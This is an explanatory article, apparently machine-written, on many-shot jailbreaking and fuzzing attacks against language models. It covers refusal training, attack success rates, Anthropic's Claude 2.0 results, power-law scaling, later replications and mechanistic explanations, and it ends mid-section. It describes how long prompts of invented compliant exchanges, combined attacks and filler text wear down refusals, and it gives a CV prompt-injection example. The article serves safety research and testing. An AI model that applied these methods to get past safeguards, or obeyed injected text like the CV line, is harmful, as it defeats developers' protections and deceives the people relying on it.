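# Many-shot jailbreaking and fuzzing-based attacks on language models

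## How models learn to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

A large language model is a program that writes text. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets past that training. Many-shot jailbreaking uses a very long prompt full of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Fuzzing, a technique borrowed from software testing, uses a program to generate large numbers of prompts, try them on a model and build on the ones that work. Developers and academics use both methods to test how reliably a model refuses.

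### How a language model continues a text

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for the tokens of a response, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that come out of a model with weights $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts). The probability of the whole response is then a product with one factor for each token:

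$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each factor depends on everything before it, up to the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. According to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post by the AI developer Anthropic, the context window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, when the post was published, some models accepted 1,000,000 tokens or more, the length of several long novels.

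A language model receives a chat as a single text. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual of a widely used software library, describes how the software takes a list of messages, each with a role (user or assistant) and some content, and joins them into one sequence with special marker tokens. In the example in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, a customer says hello, gets a greeting back and then mentions wanting new shoes. Each message in the converted text begins with a marker and the name of the role, and ends with another marker. The full text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model produces its reply by continuing from there.

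Training teaches a model to respond to these tags, but the tags are still tokens in a sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C stresses that a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token from the text so far. Similarly, an assistant message that the model produced and one that somebody else wrote and supplied as part of the history look alike once both are in the sequence.

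Models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Suppose a prompt has the lines "cold: hot", "early: late" and "tall: short", and ends with "heavy:". A capable model will very probably continue with "light", although the prompt never mentions opposites. The model's weights don't change, so the effect disappears when the examples are removed. Each example, a question with its answer, is called a shot. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, and a few-shot prompt has a handful. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues), the research paper behind Anthropic's post, notes that performance typically improves with more examples. A longer context window has room for more of them.

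### Training a model to refuse

A developer first pre-trains a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. The model gains general abilities this way, including some that the developer does not want it to use. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

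In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller set of prompts, each with the response the model ought to give. To teach refusal, the developer mixes ordinary prompts and helpful answers with harmful prompts and polite refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}\big)$$

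Here $N$ is the number of training pairs, including both ordinary answers and refusals, and $x^{(i)}$ and $y^{(i)}$ are the prompt and response of pair $i$. The probability of a whole response is the product given earlier. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability nears zero, so the loss shrinks as the model gives more probability to the responses in the training set. The paper cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that making about 5% of the training pairs refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

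Refusal training needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because a model can only infer the boundary between them from examples on both sides. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) fine-tuned six models on refusals alone, across five categories of harm, with about 700 training examples for each combination of model and category. The resulting models refused 93–100% of harmful prompts, but they also refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless ones.

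Reinforcement learning trains the language model on responses it generates. People first compare responses and mark the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the language model complies with a harmful request and the answer gets a low score, similar answers become less likely.

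Both methods move probability from one response to another. When a harmful request is worded plainly, a refusal may end up with nearly all of the probability. A harmful answer still has a small probability, because the standard final step of a language model gives every token a probability above zero.

The larger gap lies in the condition $x$. Training raises the probability of refusal after the kinds of prompt in the training set. If different text precedes the same request, the training may or may not have covered the resulting prompt. NIST uses the term mismatched generalisation for attacks that exploit this with inputs outside the range of the safety training but within the range of what the model can understand. Nothing in the loss deletes the underlying knowledge, and the model needs much of it for legitimate uses, such as helping a student with chemistry. NIST therefore warns that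 attackers can target refusal training to re-enable the capabilities it suppresses.

Newer training methods have not removed the problem, at least in small models. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and a method that learns directly from preferences between responses. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components inside the network, does not reduce general ability, and can be corrected through small edits. No method achieved all three. Their three models had eight or nine billion weights each, so the result is stronger evidence about the training methods than about any large commercial system, where developers can add other safeguards.

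### Jailbreaks and their neighbours

*SoK* (2026), a systematic review of jailbreak attacks and defences, puts the definition formally. Take a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that a model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $\mathcal{T}$ to it and sends the result:

$$P_{\text{j}} = \mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}}), \qquad R = M(P_{\text{j}})$$

The jailbreak succeeds if $\mathrm{Judge}(R, P_{\text{harm}}) = \text{true}$, meaning the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. It compares the response with $P_{\text{harm}}$ and is not given $P_{\text{j}}$, because the transformation may have changed the wording so much that the intent is hard to match. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user that is intended to get around restrictions on output, so a failed attempt also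 counts. Below, "jailbreak" means an input that works, and "attack" means any attempt.

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. In prompt injection, as the term is usually used, an attacker puts hostile instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter is the victim, the candidate has no direct access to the system, and approving a CV is not a forbidden act. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the developer's restrictions. The terms are not quite settled. NIST calls the CV case *indirect* prompt injection and reserves *direct* prompt injection for users whose own instructions compete with those of the application's designer, which can overlap with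 jailbreaking.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals. Someone who can change a model's weights can train it further on examples of compliance, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. This requires either openly available weights or a developer's public fine-tuning service. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user gets the same model. But Anil and colleagues suggest that if fine-tuning can override safety training, examples in the prompt can too, more simply and at lower cost.

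### What the attacker can see, and how testers count

Attacks differ in how much knowledge of the model they require. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model in full, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the probability of a given response. One well-known white-box method uses gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply when added after a request. A black-box attack uses only the model's inputs and outputs, which are all an ordinary customer of a commercial system has access to. NIST calls anything in between grey-box.

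Some black-box services return token probabilities along with the text, while others return only the text. Anil and colleagues left Google DeepMind's models out of one comparison because the service did not supply the probabilities they needed. Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect it, since NIST notes that attack strings found on an open model can also work on a closed one.

The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate. The tester takes $N$ harmful requests, runs the attack on each, and reports the share of responses $R_i$ that the judge counts as harmful answers to the original requests $P_i$:

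$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{Judge}(R_i, P_i) = \text{true}\right]$$

If 40 of 100 requests get such a response, the rate is 40%. The rate depends on the judge as well as the model, and researchers disagree about which judges to trust.

### Why researchers build attacks, and how they publish them

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. For language models, this was largely manual at first, with experts writing prompts and recording which ones succeeded. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes this work as slow, laborious and hard to scale, and says these problems led to automated methods.

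Model updates make testing harder. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Fuzzer*, describe a hand-written jailbreak template, a reusable text into which the tester inserts a request. It worked on one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but failed on a later one. The later version might still be vulnerable to other templates, so a red team needs new ones to test each release. Developers can also add the successful attacks to the next round of safety training. Newer models still need this testing, as *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as vulnerable despite extensive safety training.

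Publishing an attack also makes it available to people who want to misuse it. Before the many-shot paper came out, Anthropic briefed other developers in confidence. Anil and colleagues describe meeting with many language model providers to explain the attack and what they had learned about mitigating it. Anthropic went public because it expected wider knowledge to speed up a fix and wanted developers to get used to sharing such findings. It also thought the attack was so simple that others would probably discover it soon, if they had not already. Anthropic did not think the models of the time posed truly catastrophic risks, but future ones might, so it preferred to work on the weakness early.

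The paper acknowledges that malicious actors can easily adopt the method, but argues that the benefits of disclosure "currently" outweigh this risk, partly because few high-stakes fields had deployed such models. That judgement was about 2024, and applying it to stronger, more widely used models would require a new argument.

Before publishing, Yu and colleagues, at Northwestern University and Ant Group, also informed the companies whose commercial models they had tested. They offered their templates only for research, and only to people with a verified educational email address. They promised to release the fuzzer as open source so that developers could test their own models. The restriction therefore keeps finished templates away from casual users but does little to stop anyone willing to run the fuzzer and pay for the queries.

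### The two families

Many-shot jailbreaking relies on in-context learning. The attacker assembles up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and places the target request at the end. Another model can write the exchanges. Earlier researchers had tried a few such demonstrations in short prompts. The basic attack requires a long context window and a way to submit an invented conversation history, but no search or knowledge of the model's weights. In 2024, developers' programming interfaces let users submit such a history, but the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not.

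Fuzzing dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues proposed feeding random inputs to ordinary programs to see which ones made them crash. A fuzzer for language models starts from existing prompts, called seeds, and alters them with mutation operators, which are rules for turning one or more seeds into a new input. Because a harmful answer doesn't crash a language model, the fuzzer uses the judge's verdict in place of a crash to guide what it tries next. Some attacks search over individual tokens, often producing unreadable prompts, while others work on the meaning of a whole prompt. LLM-Fuzzer is the second kind and needs only black-box access. Its templates are readable prose, and a tester can use one template with many requests.

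## Many-shot jailbreaking: the attack and its power law

A many-shot prompt puts a series of invented questions and answers before the attacker's real question. Write $q_i$ and $a_i$ for the question and answer in demonstration $i$, and $q^*$ for the target question. A prompt with $n$ shots is then

$$x = (q_1, a_1,\; q_2, a_2,\; \dots,\; q_n, a_n,\; q^*)$$

With $n = 0$ only the plain request remains, which a safety-trained model will usually refuse.

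Researchers had already tried this with a small $n$ in 2023. Rao and colleagues proposed it as "few-shot hacking", and Wei and colleagues studied it as the "in-context attack". These prompts typically had 8 to 16 demonstrations, according to *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025), a later paper on strengthening the attack. The many-shot version has the same structure but used up to 256 demonstrations. Anil and colleagues judged the safety training of the time good enough to stop the short version but not the long one.

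### Three tests and five models

Anthropic's team generated the demonstrations with a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but was not trained to refuse. The team shuffled the question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a dialogue, added the target question and sent everything as a single query. The plain version of the attack therefore required a model's API (its programming interface for developers) rather than a chat website.

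Anil and colleagues ran three kinds of test:

- **Malicious use.** The helpful-only model wrote about 2,500 questions in each of four categories, based on the uses that large AI companies prohibit. The team checked 200 from each category by hand.
- **Malevolent personality.** The target model answered yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The questions came from an existing dataset.
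- **Insults.** The team took 568 harmless questions that people had written, including one about Cantonese opera, and used demonstrations in which the assistant abuses the user. The attack succeeded if the model answered with an insult.

The team used Claude 2.0 itself to judge responses to the malicious-use questions, prompting it with about 12 labelled examples of refusals and harmful answers. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 responses.

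The five target models were Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. All are from 2023, so the results are dated. The comparison across models used only the psychopathy questions, where about 128 shots were enough to make every model give the harmful answer almost every time. This shows that the weakness was not limited to one developer's models. It is weaker evidence that the attack can elicit dangerous instructions, since a one-word answer is much easier to copy from a pattern than a page of detailed advice. The detailed results for the malicious-use questions cover only Claude 2.0.

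### Results on Claude 2.0

The attack barely worked on the malicious-use questions at first. These are the success rates that Anil and colleagues reported, in per cent:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated content |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
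| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

A tester who stopped at 8 shots would have seen almost no harmful answers. At 205 shots, with a prompt of nearly 70,000 tokens, the model gave harmful answers to well over half the questions in three categories and to 39% in the fourth. The rates were still rising when the experiment ended.

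The paper gives no error bars, but every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests 256 test questions per category. With that many questions, chance could move a rate of 40% or 70% by about six percentage points either way. The rise from 8 to 205 shots is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between deception and discrimination at 205 shots could be.

The attack needed fewer demonstrations on the other two tests. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about 8 shots and more than 90% of the time after 256. On four other personality traits, including narcissism and Machiavellianism, it gave the harmful answer nearly every time with more than 128 shots.

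### Changing the labels and the topics

A standard many-shot prompt labels each turn as the user's or the assistant's, so a developer could watch for long runs of these labels. Anil and colleagues tried three other labelling schemes on the insult test. The new labels changed the initial likelihood of an insult, but each added demonstration helped the attack about as much as before. If anything, the unusual labels made the attack stronger, possibly because safety training had not covered such prompts.

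Using demonstrations on a different topic from the target question is a harder test of the attack. An attacker seeking dangerous information may have no examples of it to put in the prompt. The team kept deception as the target and took the demonstrations from other categories. The attack failed when all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category, but it worked about as well as with matching demonstrations when they came from every category except deception.

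Deception was a favourable case. When Anil and colleagues repeated the test for all four categories, leaving the target category out of the demonstrations made the attack less effective for most of them, although success still grew with more shots. They suggest that a long and varied enough prompt could become a "universal" jailbreak that works for any request. Their results partly support this, since variety helps an attack carry over to a new topic. But all the topics came from the same family of policy violations, and a model may be far less useful on a subject that requires rare expertise.

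The failure with discrimination examples also serves as a control. Those prompts were long and full of harmful answers, but they did not elicit answers about deception. On Claude 2.0, then, a long prompt and harmful text were not enough without some variety in the examples.

### Combining it with other jailbreaks

The team also combined the many-shot prompt with other attacks. One was a black-box method that makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. The team applied it to every demonstration and to the final question, which raised the probability of a harmful answer at every prompt length tested. An attacker who combines the two attacks can therefore use a shorter prompt.

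The gradient-based white-box attack produced a 20-token string that made harmful answers much more likely when the prompt had no demonstrations, but helped far less in long prompts. The team suspected that the string depended on its position, since it had been optimised without demonstrations around it. Consistent with this explanation, when they optimised a string inside a 10-shot prompt and attached it only to the final question, its effect no longer depended strongly on the number of shots.

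### A second test on HarmBench

HarmBench is a public collection of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. A separate part of the Anthropic team wrote its own code and ran the attack on 200 of these requests, again with Claude 2.0 as the target. PAIR, the best earlier black-box attack, uses one language model to repeatedly rewrite a prompt that attacks another. It had succeeded on 2% of requests. Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded on 31% with 128 shots, and on about 40% when the team combined it with other attacks.

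HarmBench's creators had scored the earlier attacks with their own classifier, while Anil and colleagues scored the many-shot attack with GPT-4. The two judges agreed on 91% of a large set of responses, and where they disagreed, GPT-4 usually rated the response harmless, so the change of judge probably did not inflate the many-shot result. HarmBench has too few distinct requests in some categories to fill a long prompt with varied examples, which may have lowered the success rate. The team called this an unofficial replication because, although the code was separate, the people worked for the same company.

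### The power law

Success rates say how often the attack works. To see how the effect builds up, Anil and colleagues measured how likely the model found a particular harmful answer, whether or not it would have written that answer itself. They took a target question $q^*$ with a harmful answer $a^*$ prepared in advance, placed $n$ demonstrations before it and computed the average negative log-likelihood:

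$$\text{NLL}(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \dots, q_n, a_n, q^*)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many choices of target and demonstrations. A lower value means the answer is more likely. In most experiments, the targets and demonstrations came from the same pool.

The measurement takes little compute. A language model computes each token's probability from the text before it, so one pass through a long prompt gives the likelihood of the first answer with no demonstrations, the second with one demonstration, and so on. The team could measure the whole curve from a single set of long prompts.

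On all three tests, the curve followed a power law:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The constant $C$ sets the starting height, which the paper calls the intercept. At one shot, the formula gives $C + K$. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the value falls as shots are added. Doubling the number of shots multiplies the part above $K$ by $2^{-\alpha}$. The constant $K$ is the floor that the curve approaches as $n$ grows.

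A power law is easiest to recognise on a log-log plot, where each step along either axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor. If $K = 0$, taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log \text{NLL}(n) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

which is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. A larger $C$ lifts the whole line, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it steeper. If $K$ is positive, the line bends and gradually levels off.

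An invented example shows what this measurement can reveal. Let $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, and suppose the harmful answer is a single word, so that its probability is $e^{-\text{NLL}}$:

| Shots | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the answer | Expected successes in 256 tries |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% | 2 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% | 21 |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 94 |

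Between 1 and 4 shots, the answer becomes about 150 times as likely, and its negative log-likelihood halves. Someone counting successes would see an increase from none to perhaps two and might take it for noise. Claude 2.0's actual success rates followed a similar pattern, staying near zero up to 8 shots and climbing steeply after 16.

The formula also gives the number of shots needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to some level $L$:

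$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L - K}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

In the invented example, reaching $L = 1$ takes 100 shots. The attacker needs 400 if safety training doubles $C$, and 10,000 if it instead halves $\alpha$. Raising the intercept delays the attack until context windows grow, while lowering the exponent makes each extra shot less useful. Anil and colleagues therefore used the two parameters to compare defences.

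When the harmful answer is long, the power law describes the direction and speed of change in the negative log-likelihood, but it doesn't give the attack's success rate. On the yes-or-no questions, a low negative log-likelihood means a high success rate. On the malicious-use questions, the values run into the hundreds because each one covers the exact wording of a whole passage. A model could give a harmful answer every time and still assign a very low probability to any particular wording.

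### How far the law reaches

The exponents were similar across the four malicious-use categories. Anil and colleagues also found power laws on six datasets unrelated to safety, such as trivia and common-sense questions. They took this as a sign that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning.

Such a law is useful for forecasting. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) points out that a curve measured on short prompts can be extended to estimate how a model would respond to more shots than its context window can hold. But the forecast holds only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the measured range, and a small floor $K$ may be hard to detect until the prompts are very long. The original fits covered prompts of up to a few hundred shots, and the team ran most of them on Anthropic's private models and data, so outsiders cannot repeat them exactly.

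The formula also breaks down at the other end. At $n = 0$ it gives an infinite value, although a model gives every answer some probability even without demonstrations. In an appendix, the team tried a version that avoids this, the bounded power law:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of shots at which the curve starts to fall noticeably. The value stays near $C + K$ when there are far fewer shots than $n_c$, and falls like the ordinary power law when there are far more. This version fitted the psychopathy results well even at small $n$, though the team acknowledged that this might only be because it has one more adjustable parameter.

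### Does the attack work better on larger models?

Anil and colleagues attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and fitted a separate power law to each. The larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of success. Anil and colleagues warn that larger models may be even more vulnerable unless developers fix the weakness.

The appendix gives a different picture of the exponent. There the team used an older family of models, with up to 52 billion weights, and fitted one formula to all sizes at once. With $N$ for the number of weights, this double scaling law is

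$$\text{NLL}(n, N) = C_n\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha_n} + C_N\left(1 + \frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha_N}$$

The left-hand term depends only on the number of shots, and the right-hand term only on model size. A larger model starts from a lower value, but the exponent for added shots, $\alpha_n$, is the same at every size. The formula fitted two harmless datasets but not the psychopathy questions. The harmless datasets were TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

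So the evidence that larger models learn *faster* from demonstrations is specific to the harmful-behaviour tests on one family of models, and this does not appear to be a general rule of in-context learning. Some of the disagreement could also come from how the curves were fitted. The right-hand term acts as a floor, and a high floor makes a curve look flatter on a log-log plot. If larger models have lower floors, their lines can look steeper even when $\alpha_n$ has not changed. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the double law failed on the psychopathy questions.

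Under both formulas, a larger model needs fewer demonstrations than a smaller one in the same family to reach the same negative log-likelihood. The formulas can't be used to compare models from different companies, because those models differ in safety training as well as size.

### Do more shots still mean more success?

Later researchers have mostly measured success rates, which cannot confirm or refute the power law directly. They can show whether longer prompts still work better. Ma and colleagues tested five open models of seven to nine billion weights, all released in 2024. They counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts produced a response that the judge, a safety classifier called Llama Guard 3, marked as harmful. These are their results for the plain many-shot attack on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, in per cent:

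| Model | 0 shots | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 | 32 | 45 | 42 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1 | 34 | 32 | 36 | 33 |
| openchat-3.6-8B | 25 | 44 | 48 | 51 | – |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0 | 1 | 3 | – | – |

Demonstrations raised the success rate on every model, consistent with the basic finding, but the rate did not climb steadily as more were added. Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 64 shots, and GLM-4-9B got nearly all of its increase from the first eight. Figures are missing where the prompt was too long for the model.

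Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the peak. Small models may make poor use of very long prompts, even ones that fit in their context windows. Alternatively, safety training may have covered many-shot prompts of certain lengths. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 specifically against long-context attacks. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that Llama 3.1 remained vulnerable after this training. When Ma and colleagues modified the attack, its success rate against the model at 64 shots rose from 45% to 74%.

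Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found an even less regular pattern. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 requests that the models refused when asked plainly. The attack success rate rose at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

To separate the effect of length from that of the number of shots, one experiment filled the same context window with 128, 512 or 2,048 demonstrations. The three curves lined up by length in tokens. They would have lined up by shot count if the number of shots had driven the attack. The number of shots mainly changed the point at which success began to fall.

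### Do the examples have to be harmful or varied?

Kim and colleagues also replaced the harmful demonstrations with harmless questions and answers, which worked at least as well on the Llama models. Even meaningless filler text could weaken refusals. These results seriously challenge the idea that the model learns harmful behaviour from the examples, because the replacements contained no harmful behaviour.

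But the prompts in these experiments also opened with an instruction designed to encourage compliance. When the researchers used a safe instruction instead, the models resisted much better. The results may therefore reflect how long prompts weaken a model's resistance to another jailbreak more than the effect of demonstrations alone.

Other evidence does suggest that length is a weakness in itself. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that surrounding a harmful request with long, harmless text made attacks more successful on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini models, though the effect depended on where the request appeared. By contrast, long prompts full of discrimination examples had failed to get answers about deception from Claude 2.0. Length and content probably both matter, to degrees that vary by model.

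Kim and colleagues found some evidence that later training changes how harmful and harmless examples affect a model. Before Llama-3.1-8B was trained to follow instructions, harmful examples made it comply more often and harmless ones did not, as the in-context learning account predicts. The finished model was more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones.

Studies also disagree about whether varied topics help. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage in mixing topics over using a single one. Ma and colleagues used an automatic search to find the best mixture for each kind of target, and found that drawing on several topics helped, though some were more useful than others. The source of the examples may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets, which the models may have been trained on, whereas Ma's team and Anthropic's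 both used models without refusal training to write new ones.

### Larger commercial models and reasoning models

The small open models in these studies are very different from the systems most people use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included several larger models in their tests for *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. Without any added defence, the many-shot attack succeeded about 10% of the time on both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 shots, it reached 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, and both rates rose with the number of shots. The attack was much less effective on these models than on Claude 2.0.

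These models were still vulnerable to an attack that escalates gradually over several turns. On the same HarmBench requests, it succeeded 46% of the time on GPT-4o and 57% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers seem to have made more progress against long lists of harmful examples than against conversations that build up to a harmful request.

The exact rates need some caution. Chen and colleagues label their main results as 32-shot, but the HarmBench figures for the two small open models match the peaks they report in the text at higher shot counts. Their rates for Llama-3.1-8B are also well above those of Ma and colleagues, although both teams used Llama Guard 3. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the number of attempts and the choice of judge can greatly change a success rate, so comparing rates within one study is safer than comparing them between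 studies.

The two Gemini 2.5 models can reason at length before they answer, but we cannot tell from the attack success rates alone whether the reasoning protected them. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that reasoning can protect a model. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, they gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computing time to reason, and a variety of attacks succeeded less often. In many cases the success rate fell towards zero, with important exceptions.

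The benefit of extra reasoning time may depend on the model's earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that it helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and less when the attack is far from anything in its training data. If so, a long reasoning step would add to good safety training but could not replace it. A direct test would be to give the same model the same many-shot prompts with different amounts of time to reason, and record both the negative log-likelihood and the success rate.

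## Why demonstrations override refusal

A many-shot prompt can override a model's trained behaviour without changing its weights. Researchers have proposed four explanations. The model may learn to comply from the examples, as it would learn any other task. It may treat the examples as evidence of what kind of assistant it is meant to act as. The examples may shift the model's internal representation of the target question away from the region that leads to refusal. Finally, long prompts may weaken refusal regardless of their content.

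More than one of these explanations can be true, because some describe how the model's probabilities change and others describe the network activity that changes them. But they lead to different predictions about which prompts should work and suggest different defences.

### Ordinary in-context learning

Anthropic's researchers favoured the first explanation, mainly because they had found power laws on harmless questions too. They measured the power laws for harmless questions on the base model, the pre-trained network that Anthropic later fine-tuned into Claude 2.0, and those for harmful questions on Claude 2.0 itself. Pre-training alone therefore seems to produce this way of learning from examples, and safety training did not remove it. Xiong and colleagues had found a related power law in 2023, in which a model's loss on the next token falls with the number of tokens before it.

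Anil and colleagues also studied the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the difference between two points gives a direction. The team averaged the activations at the user tags and at the assistant tags across 1,000 ordinary conversations, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that separates the two speakers.

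They then replaced the tags in 100 other conversations with unrelated words, such as the names of two fruits. Over the first few exchanges, the activation of each word moved towards that of the speaker it stood for. This happened even when the conversation opened with a message from the assistant, an order the model was not used to, although the activations were reversed at first.

This helps explain why unusual labels had not slowed the many-shot attack, because the model works out from the text who is speaking. But Anil and colleagues used ordinary conversations for this experiment. It shows a model learning a format from examples, and learning to comply with harmful requests could involve other parts of the network.

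### A toy model of the power law

Anil and colleagues developed a simplified model of in-context learning to explain why a power law might arise. In this model, the early layers condense each demonstration into the activation of its last token. An attention head, a component that copies information from some tokens to others, then gives equal weight to each of those last tokens and passes their average to the target question. The remaining layers use that average and the question to produce the answer.

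A prompt might pair "banana" with "yellow", "grass" with "green" and "blood" with "red", then end with "sky". Each pair contributes a slightly different signal, and the average is close to "name the colour". This explanation simplifies earlier findings that a network condenses about ten examples into a "task vector".

Write $v_i$ for the message from demonstration $i$. The head's output after $n$ demonstrations is

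$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Suppose for now that each message is a single number, drawn independently with mean $\bar v$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average $h_n$ then has the same mean and variance $\sigma^2/n$. Adding demonstrations therefore reduces the noise in the average without changing its expected value.

Let $f$ be the probability that the attack succeeds, given the question and the head's output. Write $m$ for the point where the output is exactly $\bar v$, and $d_n = h_n - \bar v$ for the deviation from it. A Taylor expansion approximates $f$ near $m$:

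$$f(m + d_n) \approx f(m) + f'(m)\,d_n + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(m)\,d_n^2$$

Now average over random choices of demonstrations. The mean of $d_n$ is zero, so the middle term disappears. The mean of $d_n^2$ is the variance, $\sigma^2/n$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[f] \approx f(m) + \frac{\sigma^2 f''(m)}{2n}$$

The gap between the success probability and its limit $f(m)$ shrinks as $1/n$, so the exponent is $-1$, or $\alpha = 1$ in the notation of the power law. Real messages have many components, so the matrix of second derivatives $H$ replaces $f''$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ replaces $\sigma^2$, and the correction becomes $\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)/(2n)$. The paper's formula omits the factor of $\tfrac12$, which doubles the correction but doesn't change the exponent.

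With the invented values $f(m) = 0.9$, $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $f''(m) = -0.1$, the expected success rate is $f(m) + \tfrac12 f''(m)\sigma^2/n = 0.9 - 0.2/n$. This gives 85% at 4 shots, 89% at 20 and 89.8% at 100. The rate rises with the number of shots because $f''(m)$ is negative. If it were positive, noise would help the attacker, and success would fall as the prompt grew.

If the limiting probability is above zero, the gap between the negative log-likelihood and its limit also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

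Anil and colleagues describe another route to the same exponent. An attention head always gives some weight to the token that marks the start of the text. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which that token's attention score falls short of a demonstration's score. Its share of the attention is then

$$w_n = \frac{e^{-\delta}}{n + e^{-\delta}} = \left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-1}, \qquad n_c = e^{-\delta}$$

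The right-hand form matches the bounded power law from the previous section, with an exponent of 1. In this version, the demonstrations work by diluting a fixed influence. If the start token has a much higher score than any demonstration, $n_c$ is large and the first few shots change little.

#### Can it explain exponents that vary?

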